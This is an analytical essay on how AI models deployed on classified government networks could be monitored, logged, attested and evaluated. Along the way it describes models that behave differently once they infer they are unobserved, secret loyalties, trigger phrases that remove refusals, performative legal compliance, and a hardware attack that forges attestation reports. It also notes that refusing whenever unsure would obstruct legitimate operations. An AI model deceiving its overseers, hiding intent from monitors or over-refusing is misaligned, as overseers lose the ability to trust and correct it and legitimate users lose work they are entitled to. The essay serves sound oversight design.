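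Anthropic's policy treats misalignment in government as a later problem. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and says the danger may apply "down the line" to models deployed within government. Claude had already been on classified networks for well over a year when that text took effect in July 2026.

The delay is understandable, because Anthropic's threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide what they are doing. A chatbot that summarises documents for an analyst hardly meets that description, though an agent that plans operations and sends instructions to other software might.

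Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers government in one respect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the report's eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, and the last is a model undermining decisions within major governments (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). But most of the safeguards in the misalignment section concern Anthropic's own use of its models, and a long appendix explains how it monitors that use. Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely, and only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if misalignment occurs. The section headings do not mention Claude Gov or classified networks.

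Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for the evaluator METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed on balance that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

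METR describes this review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the risk report, so the reviewers did not inspect any government installation or its logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR evaluated Anthropic's argument, so its verdict does not establish whether Claude Gov is safe.

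A second review had much better access but covered a different danger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers models past its research automation threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. Deploying a model where the company cannot monitor it does not by itself trigger a review.

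If, as METR reasoned in October, the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe covertly, the same limit applies to a copy on a classified network behind an air gap, and losing Anthropic's monitoring matters less than it seems. An old copy may be even safer in this respect. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, or when an agency gives an existing model more access or authority.

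Anthropic's report also relies on the idea that a model planning serious harm would probably reveal this at least once, for instance in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts this and points out that Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins during tests only when events at OpenAI prompted a large-scale review. A model is harder to catch on a network where nobody reads its reasoning than it is at Anthropic.

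Some misalignment may also appear only in particular circumstances, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Ordinary testing poorly covers many of the conditions on a secret network. The documents there are unlike anything on the commercial service, and a model might reasonably infer that it is no longer being tested. The Pentagon's testers can imitate those conditions better than Anthropic can.

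The agency also has a strong motive to monitor the model for misbehaviour. Commanders who wanted to use a model for a forbidden purpose might resent a monitor that caught them, but they would also want one that caught the model deceiving them. Monitoring for misbehaviour by the model is therefore easier to agree on than monitoring for misuse by its users, even though both need much of the same equipment. The agency would have to keep the model's reasoning along with its answers, run software that searches both for signs of deception, and have cleared staff investigate the results. It could do this without accepting Anthropic's views on surveillance or weapons.

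## Could compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

Compliance could be partly checked without exposing secrets. A signed message of a few kilobytes could leave a secret network and show which model was running there. But most breaches of the developers' red lines depend on the purpose of a request, and only someone cleared to read the prompts and the case files can establish that purpose. It is difficult to decide who that person should be and how much they may tell outsiders.

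Suppose a military intelligence unit buys phone location records from a data broker and spends a month using a model to track 2,000 Michigan residents, sending about 100 prompts a day. This violates the developer's terms, though it may be legal.

### Cleared staff from the developer

The developer's employees could get security clearances and read the exchanges that a classifier flags. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement may already work this way, but it is not public what OpenAI's cleared staff can open. Only the employees' verdict would need to leave the network. If the parties agreed in advance on a short list of verdicts, such as "no breach found" or "breach of the surveillance clause, access removed", a security reviewer would have only a few words to approve.

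An employee who found a breach could not describe it to a manager who lacked the right clearance. The company might then have to decide whether to end a large contract based on one sentence from that employee. Having a senior executive and a lawyer cleared for the same work would help. But the agency would still control which parts of the network the reviewers could enter, and the unit tracking people in Michigan might work in a part closed to them.

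The government has a serious objection too. Contractors' cleared staff already run much of the Pentagon's computing, but judging operations is not normally their job. Under this arrangement, employees of a company with its own views on surveillance and autonomous weapons would read about a mission, perhaps before it took place. Officials who resented Anthropic's reported question about the Venezuela raid would be unlikely to welcome that, and might prefer a reviewer from inside the government.

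### Logs for an inspector general

An agency could keep a tamper-evident log of every prompt and answer and open it to its inspector general, whose staff can already get clearances. Such a log relies on hashes, which are short numbers calculated from a file or message. Changing one letter of the original produces a completely different number.

Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the agency would also send the latest hash to an outsider every day. The log itself would stay on the network. The outsider would receive only the hash, which is 32 bytes long in a common version, and could not work out the prompts from it.

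A log of every exchange would be cheap to store. If a network handled 50,000 exchanges a day of 10 kilobytes each, a year's log would take up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Security is a better reason for the agency to object, because a complete record of what its analysts had asked would be valuable to a foreign spy. The agency could limit the damage from a breach by encrypting the log and deleting entries after a fixed period.

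The hash chain protects only what has been recorded. If the unit reached the model by a route that bypassed the log, the log would show no sign of it. To prevent this, the service would have to refuse to answer a prompt until it had stored it in the log.

With a complete log, an inspector general's staff could search for coordinates in the United States, find the unit's prompts and demand that the unit show its legal authority for the work. Only the staff and the congressional committees could easily make that demand. But an inspector general's job is to enforce the government's own rules, so the staff could check compliance with a developer's ban only if the Pentagon's contract included it. The secretary of defense could also halt some of their inquiries.

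### Summary statistics

The agency could instead send the developer monthly totals, such as the number of prompts, refusals and flags of each kind, so nobody outside the agency would read the prompts.

In the Michigan case, the developer might get a clue from the total number of flags. If the network handled 50,000 innocent prompts a day and a surveillance classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, the developer would see about 500 flags a day. If the classifier also caught 90 of the unit's 100 prompts, the total would rise to about 590. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 50, so the rise would stand out. But a new software tool or a crisis abroad could easily cause a similar rise. The developer could ask for an explanation, and the agency would decide what to tell it.

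Totals can also give away secrets. A sudden increase in requests to translate Persian might reveal preparations for a strike on Iran. The agency could reduce this risk by delaying the figures several months and leaving out languages and regions, but the figures would then be less useful.

Statistics on refusals would also help the military, because a developer that knew which kinds of legitimate requests its model refused could fix the problem in the next version. The Pentagon therefore has a reason to share some figures, even if it has no interest in proving that it kept to the terms.

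### Independent evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders will examine it and publish their conclusions. The same reasoning could apply to a secret network.

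Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Readers therefore knew that much of the supporting evidence was missing, but they could not check it.

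A classified review would need the same right, since the government would probably withhold even more. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was produced on weaker terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied private information but could withdraw without anyone outside being told. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected how it designed the exercise and some of its judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. An evaluator whose clearances depended on the Pentagon would face similar pressure.

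OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

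Neither company's arrangement is publicly known to cover classified work. Apollo's and Transluce's plans cover OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models. At Anthropic, even full employee access would not be enough, because Anthropic's employees could not see prompts or risk scores on the Pentagon's networks. METR might be able to examine how Anthropic trained and tested Claude Gov before delivery, but it could not find out how analysts used the model.

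To go further, evaluators would need clearances and the agency's permission to read logs. They could give a secret report to the agency and the congressional committees, and publish a short conclusion after a security review. A joint team from METR and an inspector general's office would make sense, because METR specialises in how models behave and the inspector general's staff know surveillance law and can demand a case file. The team would have to visit at unpredictable times or stay permanently, since a six-week review could easily miss a month of tracking.

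It is also unclear who should do this work. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Accenture also helps governments deploy AI, which would give it useful experience for work on a government network but also a reason not to upset its customers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

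### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets someone outside a network check which software a computer inside it has loaded. For a model on a classified network, it could work like this:

1. Before delivery, the developer and the agency agree on the exact model, classifier and logging software, and record a hash of each as its approved value.
2. When the server starts, its security hardware measures the first program by calculating its hash. That program measures the next one before running it, and so on up to the program that loads the model's weights. The hardware stores the results where ordinary software cannot overwrite them.
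3. The outsider sends in a new random number, which prevents the agency from answering with an old report.
4. The hardware signs the measurements and the random number with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
5. The outsider uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the measurements with the approved values.

This exchange takes seconds over the internet. On an air-gapped network, staff could carry the random number in and the signed report out once a week. The report contains no prompts, but it could reveal how many servers the agency runs, which may itself be secret.

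If the measurements match, the outsider has good evidence that the server loaded the approved model and classifier, because a retrained model or altered classifier would have a different hash. Such evidence would have been valuable to Anthropic, which had no technical means of checking what the Pentagon's contractors did with its weights after delivery.

Attestation cannot show why anyone used the model. The unit tracking people in Michigan could use exactly the approved software, and every measurement would match. The presence of a classifier also doesn't prove that anyone acts on its flags, unless the approved software includes the part that blocks requests or alerts a reviewer. The agency might also run a second copy of the model on a server that never sends reports.

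The agency and its contractors could also tamper with the hardware, because they control the building. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap a server's memory and extract the keys that sign such reports. Someone with a stolen key can sign false measurements. Physical security normally keeps such attackers out, but it offers no protection when the organisation under inspection runs it.

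Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that it produced a given answer. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that can, in principle, hide the data behind a calculation. Anthropic mainly intends it for customers who want to check that a service has not substituted a different model. On a classified network, the agency would instead prove to the developer what it had run.

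*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead of proving an answer at 70 to 95 times. If that means computing work, proving every answer would be impractical for most uses, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7 to 10 per cent. An outsider would have to choose the sample after the agency had committed to a log. Otherwise, the agency could choose only innocent exchanges.

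### Models that refuse illegal orders

Another proposal would put the check inside the model, so that no outsider would have to see any secrets. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should serve their users only within the law, refusing orders that would break core parts of constitutional or criminal law, whoever gives them. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

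They argue that a government's own staff now restrain it, since a soldier or tax official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prosecution. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and if agents replace enough officials, a leader who wants to break the law needs fewer people to cooperate. In the extreme case, a president planning to seize power would no longer have to persuade the army and the bureaucracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument and adds the danger of secret loyalties, where a model behaves normally in tests but covertly serves one person.

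*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) focuses mostly on domestic powers such as surveillance, policing and prosecution. It gives the example of agents that hack into citizens' devices in violation of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. It suggests that Congress fund government AI agents only if a specified test proves that they follow the law. The longer article also raises the possibility of chips that run only certified agents.

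A model that refused only illegal orders would avoid the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic. The military could do everything an any-lawful-use clause permits, and elected lawmakers would set the limits. But the model would not enforce a developer's stricter terms. If the law lets the unit buy and analyse the location records from Michigan, a law-following model should help.

The law may also allow too much, as Amodei argued about purchased data. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives a more general reason: some conduct is harmless when people do it but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A model that follows the law could not help in these cases until Congress changed the law.

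Models can also get the law or the facts wrong. An analyst might claim to have a warrant, and a model on a closed network may be unable to check. Many legal rules depend on intent, which is hard to infer from a prompt and harder to attribute to a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, but acknowledge that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to reach a court. That is especially true of secret intelligence work. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would obstruct legitimate operations, so a model could probably refuse only in flagrant cases, such as an order to hack a political opponent's phone.

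Another difficulty is that the executive branch follows its own binding interpretations of the law, usually from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Suppose that office approved the tracking in Michigan. If the model had to accept its opinion, the president's lawyers could remove the limit whenever they liked. If the model could reject it, the administration would argue that Congress, or a software company, had taken over the president's job. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good answers to the constitutional objection but want stronger ones before anyone drafts a law.

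A supplier that trained such refusals into a model without statutory backing would risk the Pentagon rejecting the model in testing, as it can with any trained-in refusal. The D.C. Circuit has also ruled that building restrictions into a model can make its supplier a supply chain risk. Even if the government objected only to refusals of lawful orders, the two sides would often disagree about which orders were lawful.

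Training may not last, either. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and attestation could expose the change but not prevent it. Somebody might also train the model to drop its refusals when it sees a secret phrase. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law during testing and behaves differently once supervision weakens. Hernandez Delgado also questions the claim that law is an easier target than human values. A model that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to make the contested moral judgements the proposal was meant to avoid.

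The idea is at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars and is not meant to present a consensus.

### What each check would reveal

The table applies each proposal to the tracking of the 2,000 people in Michigan.

| Check | What leaves the network | What it would reveal about the tracking | How it could miss it |
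|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared developer staff | A verdict from an agreed list | The flagged prompts, to the staff who read them | The unit works in an area closed to them |
| Logs open to an inspector general | A daily hash, and perhaps a later report | The prompts, the users and the claimed legal authority | The unit bypasses the log, or the secretary halts the inquiry |
| Summary statistics | Monthly totals | Perhaps an unexplained rise in flags | Ordinary changes in workload hide it |
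| Cleared independent evaluators | A short conclusion after security review | The prompts, if the logs are within their remit | They come at the wrong time or see only a selection |
| Remote attestation | Signed measurements | Nothing about the tracking; only which software the server loaded | The software is exactly as approved |
| Law-following model | Nothing | Perhaps a refusal that only the unit sees | The tracking is legal, or the model cannot tell |

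Several checks together would work better than any one alone. Attestation could show that the logging software was in place, the daily hash would expose later changes to the log, and an inspector general's staff could read the prompts with help from cleared evaluators. The developer would receive the measurements and a short conclusion, but not the prompts.

The agency would have to agree to all this, and a developer with several competitors has little power to insist. Congress could make it a condition of funding, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose for law-following agents. Congress would also have to write the ban on tracking Americans with purchased data into law for the inspector general to treat the Michigan operation as a violation in its own right.
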